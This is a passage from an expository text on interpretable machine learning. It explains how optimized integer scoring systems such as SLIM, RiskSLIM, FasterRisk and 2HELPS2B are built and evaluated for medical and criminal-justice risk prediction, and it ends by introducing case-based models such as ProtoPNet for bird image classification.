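The first term is the average logistic loss. Anna's points and the intercept add up to 1. If she is arrested, her loss is log(1 + *e*⁻¹) = 0.31, and if she is not, it is log(1 + *e*) = 1.31. Someone with a score of 4 who is never arrested has a loss of 3.05, because the model gave arrest a probability close to 1. Counting mistakes would treat this error the same as a wrong prediction for Anna.

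The second term adds λ for each feature in the model. For rule lists, λ was a share of misclassified cases, but here it is an amount of logistic loss, so the same value means something different. An analyst who finds it hard to choose λ can limit the model to, say, five features and set λ close to zero. Repeating this with each limit from one feature upwards shows how much each extra feature improves the fit.

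With 30 features, the coefficients alone can take 21³⁰ combinations, or about 5 × 10³⁹. The problem is hard because the coefficients must be whole numbers and there is a penalty on the number of features. Without these two conditions, standard software would find the best coefficients quickly.

### Why rounding fails

The usual shortcut is to fit decimals first and round them afterwards. Analysts often begin with the lasso, which adds a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets many of them to exactly zero. Rudin and colleagues show what rounding can then do:

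$$[5.3,\ 6.1,\ 0.31,\ 0.30,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.24,\ \dots,\ 0.05] \;\to\; [5,\ 6,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ \dots,\ 0]$$

Each of the small coefficients has little effect alone, but the five largest of them add up to 1.35. For someone who meets all five conditions and whose risk would otherwise be 50%, they raise the risk to 79%, and rounding them to zero removes that increase.

Rudin, in *Scoring Systems*, gives a case from a project on predicting seizures in hospital patients. An elastic net, which combines the lasso penalty with one on the squares of the coefficients, produced the middle column below:

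| Feature | Fitted coefficient | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Certain rhythmic patterns in the brain recording | 1.42 | 1 |
| Prior seizure | 0.31 | 0 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 0.21 | 0 |
| Patterns with fast or sharp activity | 0.26 | 0 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 0.25 | 0 |
| Intercept | −2.54 | −3 |

Before rounding, the usual formula gives a risk of 48% for a patient with all five features and 25% for a patient with only the first. Rounding the coefficients leaves a single feature in the model, and both patients then have a risk of 12%.

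Multiplying everything by ten before rounding gives 14, 3, 2, 3 and 3 points, with an intercept of −25. The developers of SAPS II, a widely used intensive care score, followed the same rule. The rule preserves the proportions, but the points are harder to add, and the analyst must divide the total by ten before turning it into a probability. Without that step, the calculated risk for a patient with only the first feature would be about 0.002% instead of 25%.

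The lasso can distort the model even before rounding. Its penalty has to be large to leave only a few features, and a large penalty also shrinks the remaining coefficients. When the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale and the model predicts a number, the lasso reduces every coefficient by the same amount. Suppose the unpenalised coefficients are 3, 2 and 1.5. To remove the third, the lasso must subtract 1.5 from all of them, which leaves 1.5 and 0.5. The first feature now counts three times as much as the second instead of one and a half times. A penalty on the number of features would drop the third and leave the others at 3 and 2.

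In *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) used linear models to predict crime in 1,993 cities from 100 features. With all the features, the model explained 84% of the variation. A lasso with a penalty strong enough to leave four features explained 25%. A model with four features chosen using a direct penalty on the number of features explained 81%. Refitting the lasso's four features without a penalty could recover part of the loss, but the lasso may have picked the wrong four.

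### SLIM: counting mistakes directly

Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, avoided rounding by searching only among whole numbers. Their method, SLIM, builds scoring systems that answer yes or no. It minimises the share of misclassified cases plus a penalty for each feature, and works as follows:

1. The analyst lists the values each coefficient may take, usually −10 to 10.
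2. SLIM creates an error variable for each training case, which is 0 or 1, and an inequality that forces it to be 1 if the points put the case on the wrong side of the cut-off.
3. It creates a similar variable for each feature, which must be 1 if the feature's coefficient is not zero.
4. A general-purpose solver finds the coefficients with the lowest total by branch and bound, as in the search for rule lists.

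The objective also penalizes the size of the coefficients, but too lightly to affect accuracy or the number of features. A model that gives two features 2 points each can make the same predictions as one that gives them 1 point each, and this penalty makes SLIM return the model with the smaller coefficients.

SLIM separated poisonous from edible mushrooms without error in cross-validation on 8,124 records. It needed 7 coefficients, compared with 21 for the lasso. But SLIM doesn't produce probabilities, and large datasets can slow it down because it needs an error variable for every case.

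### RiskSLIM: cutting planes and branching

RiskSLIM uses the logistic loss because it must produce probabilities. This loss is a curve, and solvers of the kind SLIM uses can handle only straight lines and flat surfaces, so RiskSLIM replaces the curve with tangents. The curve bends upward, so each tangent touches it at one point and lies below it everywhere else. Taking the highest tangent at each point gives an approximation that never exceeds the true loss. With more than one coefficient, the tangents are flat surfaces called cutting planes.

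An example with one coefficient shows how this works. Suppose 85 of 100 patients had a seizure, and the model has a single coefficient *b*, a whole number from −5 to 5, with no intercept or penalty. The average loss is

$$0.85\log(1+e^{-b}) + 0.15\log(1+e^{b})$$

The algorithm starts with a tangent at *b* = 0. At each later step, it picks the value of *b* where the approximation is lowest, calculates the true loss there and adds a tangent:

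| Value of *b* | Lowest point of the approximation | True loss at *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | none yet | 0.693 |
| 5 | −1.057 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.327 | 0.427 |
| 1 | 0.396 | 0.463 |
| 2 | 0.427 | 0.427 |

In the last row, the approximation and the true loss agree. No value of *b* can have a loss below 0.427, so 2 is the best coefficient. The algorithm proved this after calculating the loss at four of the eleven possible values.

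The standard version of this method has trouble when there are many coefficients. At every step, it must find the whole-number solution with the lowest approximate loss and prove that no other is lower, and each new plane makes this harder. In a test with 20 features and 50,000 artificial cases, Ustun and Rudin found that it stalled at step 86 and that its best model after six hours was still poor.

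RiskSLIM never has to solve that whole-number problem from scratch. It starts with all permitted coefficients as one region and repeats these steps:

1. It ignores the whole-number requirement and finds the lowest point of the approximation in one region, which is quick.
2. If a coefficient there is a fraction, such as 5.5, it splits the region in two. The coefficient must be at most 5 in one part and at least 6 in the other.
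3. If all the coefficients are whole numbers, it calculates the true loss, adds a cutting plane at that point and keeps the model if it is the best so far.
4. It discards any region whose lower bound is no better than the best model's score.

The search ends when no remaining region can contain a better model. On the same test problem, a basic version came within 10% of the optimal score in 9 minutes and found the best model in 234 minutes. If the user stops the search early, it reports the optimality gap as a percentage of the best model's score.

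RiskSLIM reads the training data only when it calculates a true loss, for example to add a cutting plane. For a fixed number of features, its running time therefore grows linearly with the number of cases. If the features are yes-or-no conditions, each total is a whole number within a known range, so the program can calculate the loss for every possible total once and look it up afterwards.

### Better ways to round and polish

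RiskSLIM can discard more regions when it finds a good model early, so Ustun and Rudin added two quick procedures that turn fractional coefficients into a good set of whole numbers.

The first, sequential rounding, rounds one coefficient at a time. With three fractional coefficients, it tries rounding each one up and down, calculates the full objective for all six options and keeps the best. It then repeats this with the four options for the remaining two coefficients and the two options for the last. Each choice takes the earlier ones into account. If five related features have coefficients of about 0.3, ordinary rounding would set all five coefficients to 0, while sequential rounding might raise one to 1 and set the others to 0, which preserves some of their joint effect.

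The second procedure, discrete coordinate descent, refines the result. It tries every permitted value for each coefficient, holding the others fixed, and makes the single change that lowers the objective most. It repeats this until no single change helps. For example, it might raise the points for a prior seizure from 1 to 2, which could then allow it to drop another feature.

Polishing can still miss a better model that requires two changes at once. Suppose a score gives 2 points for "aged 60 or over", but "aged 65 or over" would predict slightly better. Removing the first condition alone makes the predictions worse, and adding the second alone adds a penalty of λ but improves the predictions little. The polishing step makes neither change, whereas the full search would find the swap.

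Analysts can also use both procedures without the full search to convert an ordinary logistic regression into points. This is faster, but they get no proof of how good the result is and may not be able to meet requirements such as a limit on false positives.

### Adding an expert's requirements

The sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital wanted a score to screen patients for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Ustun and Rudin had the records of 1,922 patients, with 33 yes-or-no features, and 76.9% of the patients had the disorder. The doctors set three requirements:

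- The score must flag at most 20% of the patients without apnoea. These are the false positives.
- It must use at most five features.
- Its points must agree with medical knowledge, so hypertension, for example, could not lower the score.

SLIM can state each of these as a simple restriction. For hypertension, the permitted coefficients become 0 to 10 instead of −10 to 10. The feature variables must add up to at most five. About 444 patients did not have apnoea, so their error variables must add up to no more than 88. Within these limits, SLIM looked for the score that detected the most patients with the disorder. After an hour, it produced this table:

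| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | +4 |
| Hypertension | +4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | +2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | +2 |
| Female | −6 |

A patient who scores more than 1 point screens positive. A 50-year-old man with a body mass index of 32 scores 2 and screens positive, while a woman of the same age and body mass index scores −4 and does not. If she were 62 and had hypertension, she would score 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4 and screen positive.

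In cross-validation, the score detected 61.4% of patients with apnoea and wrongly flagged 20.9% of those without it. The false-positive rate is slightly above the doctors' limit because SLIM can enforce the limit only on the training data. This rate ranged from 15% to 30% across individual test samples.

Ustun and Rudin compared SLIM with eight other methods, and only the lasso and the elastic net also met all the requirements. The lasso detected 29.3% of the patients with apnoea and the elastic net 44.2%. The lasso flagged only 8.6% of healthy patients, which was below the permitted limit, so it could have detected more cases with a looser threshold, but SLIM still detected more when the methods were compared at equal false-positive rates. Finding an acceptable lasso model meant trying 39,000 settings, fewer than 5% of which met the doctors' requirements. A linear model with 30 features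 detected 66.0% of the patients with apnoea at a similar false-positive rate, about five percentage points more than SLIM's short table.

Even this table is easy to misread. A woman screens positive if she meets at least two of three conditions, which are being 60 or over, having hypertension and having a body mass index of at least 40. A man screens positive if he is 60 or over, has hypertension or has a body mass index of at least 30. Ustun and Rudin report a verbal summary, which their collaborators helped to work out, in which a woman screens positive if her body mass index is at least 40 and she is either 60 or over or has hypertension. That summary misses a woman of 62 with hypertension and a normal weight, who scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and so screens positive.

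These rules also show that a points table with a cut-off can represent some combinations of features. A body mass index of 32 adds 2 points for both men and women, but it can decide the result only for men.

RiskSLIM accepts similar restrictions. An expert can require it to include "male" or "female" but not both, to use at most three age thresholds, or to give a particular group of patients a risk of at least 90%. SLIM can also discourage the use of a feature without forbidding it. If a feature is expensive to measure, the analyst can raise its penalty by 0.02, so that SLIM uses it in place of a cheaper one only if this improves training accuracy by more than two percentage points. For a feature with 100 missing values among 2,000 patients, the analyst can fill in the gaps and add 100/2,000, or 0.05, to its penalty.

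As with trees, if a scoring system is proven optimal, the search can't be the cause of a poor result. Comparing optimal systems therefore shows how much a requirement worsens performance. If the best system with at most five features performs much worse than the best with eight, the size limit is responsible.

### How failure shows

A risk score can rank people well and still give the wrong probabilities. It is calibrated if the predicted risks match what happens, so that about 73 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 73% are arrested. To check this, an analyst compares the two figures at each score:

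| Score | People | Predicted risk | Arrested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 26.9% | 27.0% | 0.1 points |
| 1 | 100 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 100 | 73.1% | 65.0% | 8.1 points |

Ustun and Rudin summarise such a table by the average difference, weighted by the number of people at each score. That average is 4.6 percentage points in this invented example. Here the risk rises less between scores of 1 and 2 than the formula predicts.

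The AUC measures ranking separately. It is the share of pairs of one arrested person and one person who was not arrested in which the arrested person has the higher score. Doubling all the points and the intercept would leave the ranking unchanged but raise Anna's predicted risk from 73% to 88%. A model that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated on its training data but cannot tell people apart. An analyst therefore has to check both calibration and the AUC.

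One remedy for poor calibration is to replace the formula's probabilities with observed rates, but these are unreliable for scores that few people have. Rudin's slides reproduce a table from the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, which scored offenders from 0 to 14. Among those sent to prison or jail, 17.0% of the 47 with a score of 1 were arrested again, compared with 9.9% of the 181 with a score of 2. A score of 2 probably does not mean a lower risk than a score of 1.

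Another warning sign is a feature worth more points than all the others combined. In the seizure model with coefficients multiplied by ten, the first feature is worth 14 points and the other four add up to 11. With a cut-off of 12, the first feature alone would decide every case. Rudin and colleagues describe an imaginary doctor who starts with more than 70 variables, fits a lasso, rounds the coefficients and ends up with an inaccurate model that uses a single feature. To avoid this, the analyst can lower λ and search directly for whole-number coefficients. If one feature still dominates a model that the solver has proved optimal, rounding is not the cause, and the analyst should check whether that feature records the outcome.

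Thresholds that are too coarse are harder to detect, because the calibration table may look perfect. The recidivism score treats everyone aged 25 to 39 alike. Suppose 100 people in this age range have a score of 1, which predicts a 50% risk of arrest. Half are under 30, and 65% of them are arrested. The rest are 35 or over, and 35% of them are arrested. The overall rate matches the prediction, but the prediction is 15 points too low for the younger group and 15 points too high for the older one. The analyst can find this by comparing age groups among people with the same score. Finer thresholds would help, but each one adds a feature, and RiskSLIM already takes up to an hour with a few dozen features.

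## Faster solvers and clinical use of scoring systems

In 2021, it took about an hour to find a provably optimal risk score for a dataset with thousands of cases and tens of features. Solvers have since passed Rudin's target of a tenfold increase for linear models with decimal coefficients. In 2026, one solver took 37 minutes to prove a model optimal for 2,300 cases with 89,989 features. Programs can now build good scores with whole-number points within minutes, but they do not prove that the scores are optimal. The target still seems unmet for provably optimal scores of this kind.

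### FasterRisk

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, gave up the proof to gain speed. RiskSLIM searches among whole numbers from the start, whereas FasterRisk leaves them until the end:

1. It finds an accurate model with decimal coefficients and only a few features.
2. It swaps features to collect other models that are almost as good.
3. It turns each of these models into a table of points.

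Step 1 uses beam search, which develops several partial models side by side. The program tries each feature alone and keeps the ten best one-feature models. It then tries adding every other feature to each of the ten, keeps the ten best results, and continues until it reaches the size limit. Each addition first gets a quick trial that adjusts only the new coefficient, and the program refits all the coefficients only for the most promising additions. With 100 features and a limit of five, there are about 75 million possible sets of five features, but beam search makes only 4,000 quick trials and at most 410 full refits.

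This shortcut assumes that a good five-feature model contains a good four-feature model. A patient's weight today and weight last month might each predict little about the risk of heart failure, while the gain between them predicts a lot. A linear model can capture the gain by giving the two weights coefficients with opposite signs. But if neither weight ever ranks in the top ten, the search never tries the pair.

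In step 2, the program removes one feature at a time, tries up to 50 replacements and keeps every model whose loss is at most 30% above the best. Here is one of the resulting scores, which predicts whether a breast lesion is malignant:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Irregular shape | +4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | +2 |
| Aged 45 or over | +1 |
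| Aged 60 or over | +3 |

A 50-year-old with an irregular lesion scores 5, which means a risk of 65.4%. Another scoring system built from the same data includes a line for oval shape instead of "aged 45 or over". The two have almost the same AUC on test data, 0.859 and 0.853, so a doctor can choose the one that makes more medical sense.

Step 3 multiplies the coefficients before rounding them. Liu and colleagues give an example of a lasso model whose largest coefficients are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47 and 0.23. Ordinary rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. FasterRisk does not start from a lasso, but the same numbers show why multiplying helps. Multiplied by 3.45, they round to 5, 3, 3, 2 and 1, which roughly preserves their proportions. The program usually tries 20 multipliers, up to the one that raises the largest coefficient to 5, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The formula for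 the risk then divides by the multiplier *m*:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(\text{score}+b_0)/m\big)}$$

The user never sees *m*, because it affects only the table of risks. In the breast score, *m* is about 3.1, so each point multiplies the odds by about 1.4, compared with 2.7 in a RiskSLIM score.

Liu and colleagues gave RiskSLIM 15 minutes per model on six datasets. It finished on the small breast-lesion dataset, but on the others it could finish only models with at most seven features for mushrooms, four for income, three for bank marketing, two for COMPAS and one for credit risk. FasterRisk finishes within minutes. It also had the highest AUC in both training and testing, and it stayed ahead when RiskSLIM had an hour. This is partly because FasterRisk chooses from more models. With five features and a multiplier of 3, it has about 3⁵, or 243, times as many possible scores. RiskSLIM certifies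 optimality only among scores without a multiplier, so a score it proves optimal can still perform worse than a FasterRisk score.

FasterRisk does come with a guarantee about rounding. Rounding can raise the average logistic loss by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} l_i^2 \sum_{j} u_j(1-u_j)\,x_{ij}^2}$$

*u*ⱼ is the fractional part of coefficient *j*. A whole-number coefficient adds nothing to the bound, and one that ends in .5 adds the most. The number *l*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, limits how steeply the loss for case *i* can change. Suppose a model has a whole-number intercept and five coefficients that end in .5, each condition holds for half the cases, and every *l*ᵢ is 0.5. Rounding can then raise the average loss by at most 0.40. This bound is weak, since predicting 50% for everyone gives a loss of only 0.69. With a multiplier of 3 and the same fractional parts, the bound falls to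 0.13.

The guarantee only compares the points with the decimal model they came from. It does not establish that beam search found the best decimal model or that the table of points is the best possible.

### Proof for sparse linear models

*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) supplies a proof of optimality for the decimal model. Its program looks for the linear model that uses at most a given number of features and minimizes the loss plus a penalty on the squared coefficients. It uses branch and bound, where each branch requires some features, forbids others and leaves the rest undecided. To calculate a lower bound for a branch, the program lets undecided features be partly in the model, so that three features might together count as one toward the limit. This relaxed problem is much easier to solve, and no real model in the branch can have a lower penalized loss than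 its solution.

The program runs on a graphics processor, or GPU, a chip that performs the same calculation on many numbers at once. An earlier program also used a GPU but handled one branch at a time, while Liu and Lodi's program processes many together. Branches have different numbers of undecided features, so the program fills the gaps in their lists with placeholder values so that the GPU can sort all the lists in one operation.

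They allowed three hours for each problem. All the problems in this table have yes-or-no outcomes:

| Data | Cases | Features | Features allowed in model | One branch at a time | Many branches together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 500 | 500 | 10 | Unfinished, gap 70% | 4,348 s |
| Artificial | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10 | Unfinished, gap 55% | 161 s |
| Artificial | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 7,790 s | 101 s |
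| Drug discovery | 2,300 | 89,989 | 5 | 19 s | 34 s |
| Drug discovery | 2,300 | 89,989 | 45 | Unfinished, gap 0.06% | 2,198 s |

The problem with 500 features took over 40 times as long as the one with 16,000. The features in the artificial data are highly correlated, and 500 cases are probably too few to show which features matter, so the program had to examine 3.8 million branches. The number of features alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Two leading commercial solvers finished none of the artificial problems in the table.

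The proof does not cover whole-number coefficients, but it can still help an analyst judge a table of points, because dividing the points by their multiplier gives an ordinary linear model with decimal coefficients. So no table with the same number of features, within the same limits on its coefficients, can beat the certified model on the same objective. If the certified model has an objective value of 0.400 and a FasterRisk table has 0.404, no other such table can improve on the FasterRisk table by more than 0.004. If the gap is large, the analyst cannot tell whether the table is poor or whether no whole-number table could do better.

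Liu and Lodi's program can also list every set of features whose best model is within a chosen margin of the optimum. FasterRisk swaps only one feature at a time, so it can miss good models that differ from its first one in two or more features.

Proving that a score's points are optimal remains harder. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) gave a commercial solver ten minutes to find each of three kinds of whole-number score, including SLIM and RiskSLIM, on eight public datasets with 3 to 113 features. On several datasets, the solver ran out of time before proving its score optimal. The unproven scores could still predict well. On income data with 32,561 people, RiskSLIM reached a test AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.894 for boosted trees.

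### Other ways to build a score

RiskSLIM and FasterRisk both minimise logistic loss, using features that the analyst has prepared. Other recent methods pursue different goals:

| Method | What it optimises | Guarantee | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoScore | The fit of a regression, after ranking and grouping the features | None | Public and hospital datasets |
| Gradient-boosted scores | The loss, one rule at a time | None | 12 datasets, each split at random 50 times |
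| Net-benefit scores | The value of decisions at several risk thresholds | Optimal if the solver finishes | Eight public datasets |
| Joint scores and thresholds | The cost of putting patients in the wrong risk category | Optimal if the solver finishes | 1,679 hospital admissions |
| Checklists built by language models | The ranking of patients by a few one-point rules | None | Eight hospital tasks and two outside groups of patients |

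AutoScore automates what medical researchers have long done by hand. It ranks the features by importance, divides numeric ones into ranges, fits a regression and converts the coefficients into non-negative points. Every range gets its own entry, so the scoring tables tend to be long.

*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) presents a method for building shorter risk scores. The method adds one yes-or-no condition at a time, each chosen to correct the remaining errors. If it chooses "aged 60 or over" in several rounds, it combines the points into a single rule. On four classification tasks, the scores averaged 17.0 rules, about 60% fewer than AutoScore's 41.4. On tasks that involved predicting when an event would happen, the reduction was only 16%. The shorter scores also had a higher AUC on all four classification tasks, by 0.002 to 0.023. But 17 rules are still far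 too many for most people to memorise, and the points are decimals, such as 1.1 for smoking in a heart-failure score. Georgantas and Richiardi did not compare their method with FasterRisk.

Chi and Birbil's own method starts from the decision that follows the prediction. If a doctor treats everyone whose risk is at least *p*, the net benefit is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

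A doctor who treats patients once their risk reaches 20% will accept four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive does a quarter as much harm as a true positive does good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a score flags 80 of them along with 120 healthy people. The score's net benefit is 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.05. Treating everyone would give 0.10 − 0.90 × 0.25 = −0.125, which is worse than treating nobody, which gives 0.

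The method chooses points and cut-offs that maximise the average net benefit over thresholds from 0% to 90%. This is a sensible aim, but Chi and Birbil found no statistically significant difference in net benefit between their scores and those of any other method on the eight datasets.

Hospitals often want to improve a score they already use. In *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the Johns Hopkins tool for predicting falls, which sorts patients into low, moderate and high risk. The records are hard to learn from because about 80% of patients received intensive precautions, such as bed alarms. If such a patient did not fall, nobody knows whether the precautions were necessary. The researchers therefore labelled patients who fell as high-risk and those who neither fell nor received intensive precautions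 as low-risk, and left the other 38,643 patients out of the training data.

Their method can choose points and thresholds together, with a minimum gap between thresholds so that the moderate category does not disappear. But in the hospital study, they adjusted only the points and kept the old thresholds, because changing the thresholds would have disrupted care protocols. On test data, the new score correctly classified 42 of 88 high-risk patients, compared with 26 for the old one, and 84% of low-risk patients, up from 71%.

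Some of the new point values look strange. Altered awareness rose from 1 point to 13, while a fall in the past six months dropped from 5 points to 1. The labels may partly explain this. If nurses almost always take precautions with confused patients, few confused patients can appear in the low-risk group, and confusion will look like a very strong predictor of falls. The test data have the same labels, so testing on them cannot reveal this problem.

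Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, use a language model to invent the conditions. Their system, AgentScore, builds checklists in which every rule is worth one point:

1. The language model proposes rules of permitted types, such as thresholds, ratios and changes over time. It sees summary statistics but no individual patient records.
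2. An ordinary program tests each rule on data and rejects those that predict poorly or largely duplicate another rule.
3. A second language model rejects rules that make no medical sense.
4. A third assembles a short checklist and revises it according to its measured performance. The program then sets the cut-off.

One checklist predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis. A patient gets one point each for lung function at least 15% below its five-year best, lung function at or below 50% of the expected value, lung function at or below 30% of the expected value, and long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. A patient whose lung function is 28% of the expected value is high risk on that measurement alone, because it meets both the 50% and 30% thresholds.

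Across eight hospital tasks, AgentScore had an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for AutoScore, 0.68 for FasterRisk and 0.66 for RiskSLIM. FasterRisk and RiskSLIM had to choose from prepared features, so better conditions may explain part of AgentScore's lead over them. When the language model wrote checklists without the data tests, the average AUC fell to 0.59. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also trained a checklist on British cystic fibrosis patients and tested it on Canadian ones, where it ranked patients better than existing lung transplant guidelines.

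In a survey of 18 clinicians, 81% of judgements favoured deploying the AgentScore checklist over a FasterRisk score. The clinicians had to assume that both were equally accurate, so the result reflects only their views of the format. It suggests that some doctors dislike negative and unequal points, even in a five-line table.

### 2HELPS2B in hospitals

Critically ill patients can have seizures that are visible only in a recording of the brain's electrical activity, or EEG. Continuous monitoring can detect them, but it requires scarce equipment and specialists. Aaron Struck, Berk Ustun and colleagues published a score in 2017 to help decide who needs it. They built it with RiskSLIM, and its name, 2HELPS2B, is a reminder of its six lines:

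| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than 2 per second (2H) | +1 |
| Epileptiform discharges (E) | +1 |
| Certain patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both (L) | +1 |
| Patterns with additional fast or sharp activity, called "plus" features (P) | +1 |
| Prior seizure (S) | +1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges (2B) | +2 |

The risk of a seizure is about 5% at 0 points, 12% at 1, 27% at 2 and 50% at 3. A patient with a prior seizure and epileptiform discharges scores 2, so their risk is about 27%.

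The development data came from 5,427 recordings of 4,772 patients at three hospitals. In cross-validation, the score had an AUC of about 0.82, and its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Cross-validation on these data could not test whether the score would work at other hospitals, where the patients may differ and specialists may read recordings differently.

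In 2020, Struck and colleagues tested the unchanged score on 2,111 other patients at six hospitals. The average difference between predicted and observed risk was 4.0 points, which was not significantly worse than before. The study excluded patients who had suffered a cardiac arrest, so it does not show that the score works for them.

The same study also examined how long to monitor each patient, which the original accuracy figures could not show. The researchers calculated the score from the first hour of recording and then tracked when seizures occurred. Patients with 0 points needed one hour of monitoring for their risk of a later seizure to fall below 5%. Those with 1 point needed about 12 hours, and those with 2 or more needed at least 24. Hospitals can base a monitoring policy directly on these times.

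Rudin and her collaborators have reported that hospitals using 2HELPS2B monitor each patient for less time, which lets them monitor more patients with the same equipment. This affects care, but it does not show that patients recover better. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the health of similar patients treated with and without the score, and count the seizures that shorter monitoring misses.

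## Building a model that reasons from cases

A finished rule list or points table can be used to make predictions without the training data, but a case-based model still needs some of the past cases, whether it works with tabular data or images.

### Neighbours, prototypes and distance

The simplest case-based method, *k*-nearest neighbours, needs no training. It stores every past case, finds the *k* cases closest to the new one and predicts their most common outcome. The result depends on how one measures closeness. Suppose the clinic has a new patient who is 30 and booked 40 days ahead, and two past patients on file:

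| Past patient | Age | Days booked ahead | Outcome | Distance from new patient | Distance after dividing ages by five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 20 | Attended | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| B | 55 | 41 | Missed | 25.0 | 5.1 |

With the original numbers, A is closer, so the model predicts attendance. But a difference of 25 years may matter less here than a difference of 20 days. If the clinic divides every age by five before measuring distance, B is closer and the model predicts a missed appointment.

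One can say that the clinic changed its distance so that age counts for less. One can also say that it kept the ordinary straight-line distance and changed how it represents patients, since a 30-year-old now has the number 6. In symbols, the two descriptions are the same:

$$d(x, x') = \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(x') \rVert$$

Here φ converts a case into a new representation, and the latent space is the space of these representations. Rudin and colleagues therefore treat learning a distance and learning a representation as one problem. Early methods learned how much to stretch each feature so that cases with the same outcome moved together and cases with different outcomes moved apart. A neural network can learn a far more complicated φ. Two photographs of the same sparrow may differ in almost every pixel and still lie close together in the network's latent space.

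Comparing a new case with every stored one is slow, and the nearest neighbour may be an unusual case that is little help to the user. Prototype methods instead compare the new case with a few typical ones. Learning vector quantization, one of the earliest, adjusts its prototypes one training case at a time. Suppose the prototype for missed appointments is a booking made 40 days ahead, and it is the nearest prototype to the next training case, a patient who booked 50 days ahead. If that patient missed the appointment, the prototype might move a tenth of the way towards 50 days, to 41, whereas if the patient attended, it would move the same distance away, to 39.

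### Why parts work better for images

Comparing whole cases causes trouble when a new case resembles different past cases in different ways. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a strawberry cheesecake, whose recipe may share its topping with a strawberry pancake and the rest with a plain cheesecake. Photographs have the further problem that the same object can appear anywhere in the frame. Here is an invented example with photographs divided into four regions:

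| Region | New photograph | Stored photograph of species A | Stored photograph of species B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Leaves | Head of A | Leaves |
| Top right | Head of A | Sky | Head of B |
| Bottom left | Leaves | Wing of A | Leaves |
| Bottom right | Wing of A | Sky | Wing of B |

A region-by-region comparison matches the new photograph to species B twice, because of the leaves, and never to species A. A model that searches the whole photograph for each stored part finds the head and wing of A and neither part of B, so it identifies the species correctly.

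In 2018, Oscar Li and colleagues built a neural network that compared whole images with prototypes in latent space. It recognised handwritten digits using 15 prototypes, and a second network, the decoder, turned each prototype back into a picture. However, the decoder could not produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network, which compares parts of images instead of whole images. Its prototypes are parts of real training images, so it needs no decoder.

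### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet to recognise 200 bird species from a standard collection of 11,788 photographs. It classifies a new photograph in four steps:

1. An encoder, which is an ordinary image network without its final layer, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 locations holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describe roughly one patch of the image.
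2. The network compares every location with every prototype. A prototype is a list of the same length, and each species has ten of them, which makes 2,000 in all.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 locations.
4. For each species, it multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

The similarity between a patch *z* and a prototype *p* depends on the squared distance *d*² between them in latent space:

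$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}, \qquad d^2 = \lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when the patch and the prototype are identical. Similarity is highest then and falls towards zero as the distance grows. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an image of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of its own species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

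An invented classification with two species and two prototypes each shows the rest of the calculation. Suppose the grid has only four locations, and the similarities to the clay-coloured sparrow's head are 0.4, 3.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The network keeps 3.9. It does the same for the other prototypes:

| Prototype | Highest similarity | Weight for its own species | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 3.9 | 1.1 | 4.29 |
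| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.80 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.68 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.50 |

The clay-coloured sparrow gets 7.09 points and the Brewer's sparrow 4.18. The network converts the totals into probabilities with the same kind of formula as a risk score uses, and a lead of 2.91 points gives the clay-coloured sparrow 95%. If a leaf hid the bird's head and both head similarities fell to 0.5, the totals would be 3.35 and 3.10, and the probability would drop to 56%, so a user can see that the high probability depends on the head.

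To show a prototype to the user, the program enlarges its similarity map to the size of the training image and draws a box around the strongest 5%. The box may not show what the network actually compared.

### Three stages of training

The training images are labelled only by species, not by parts such as heads or wings, so ProtoPNet has to find useful parts by itself. Chen and colleagues train it in three stages.

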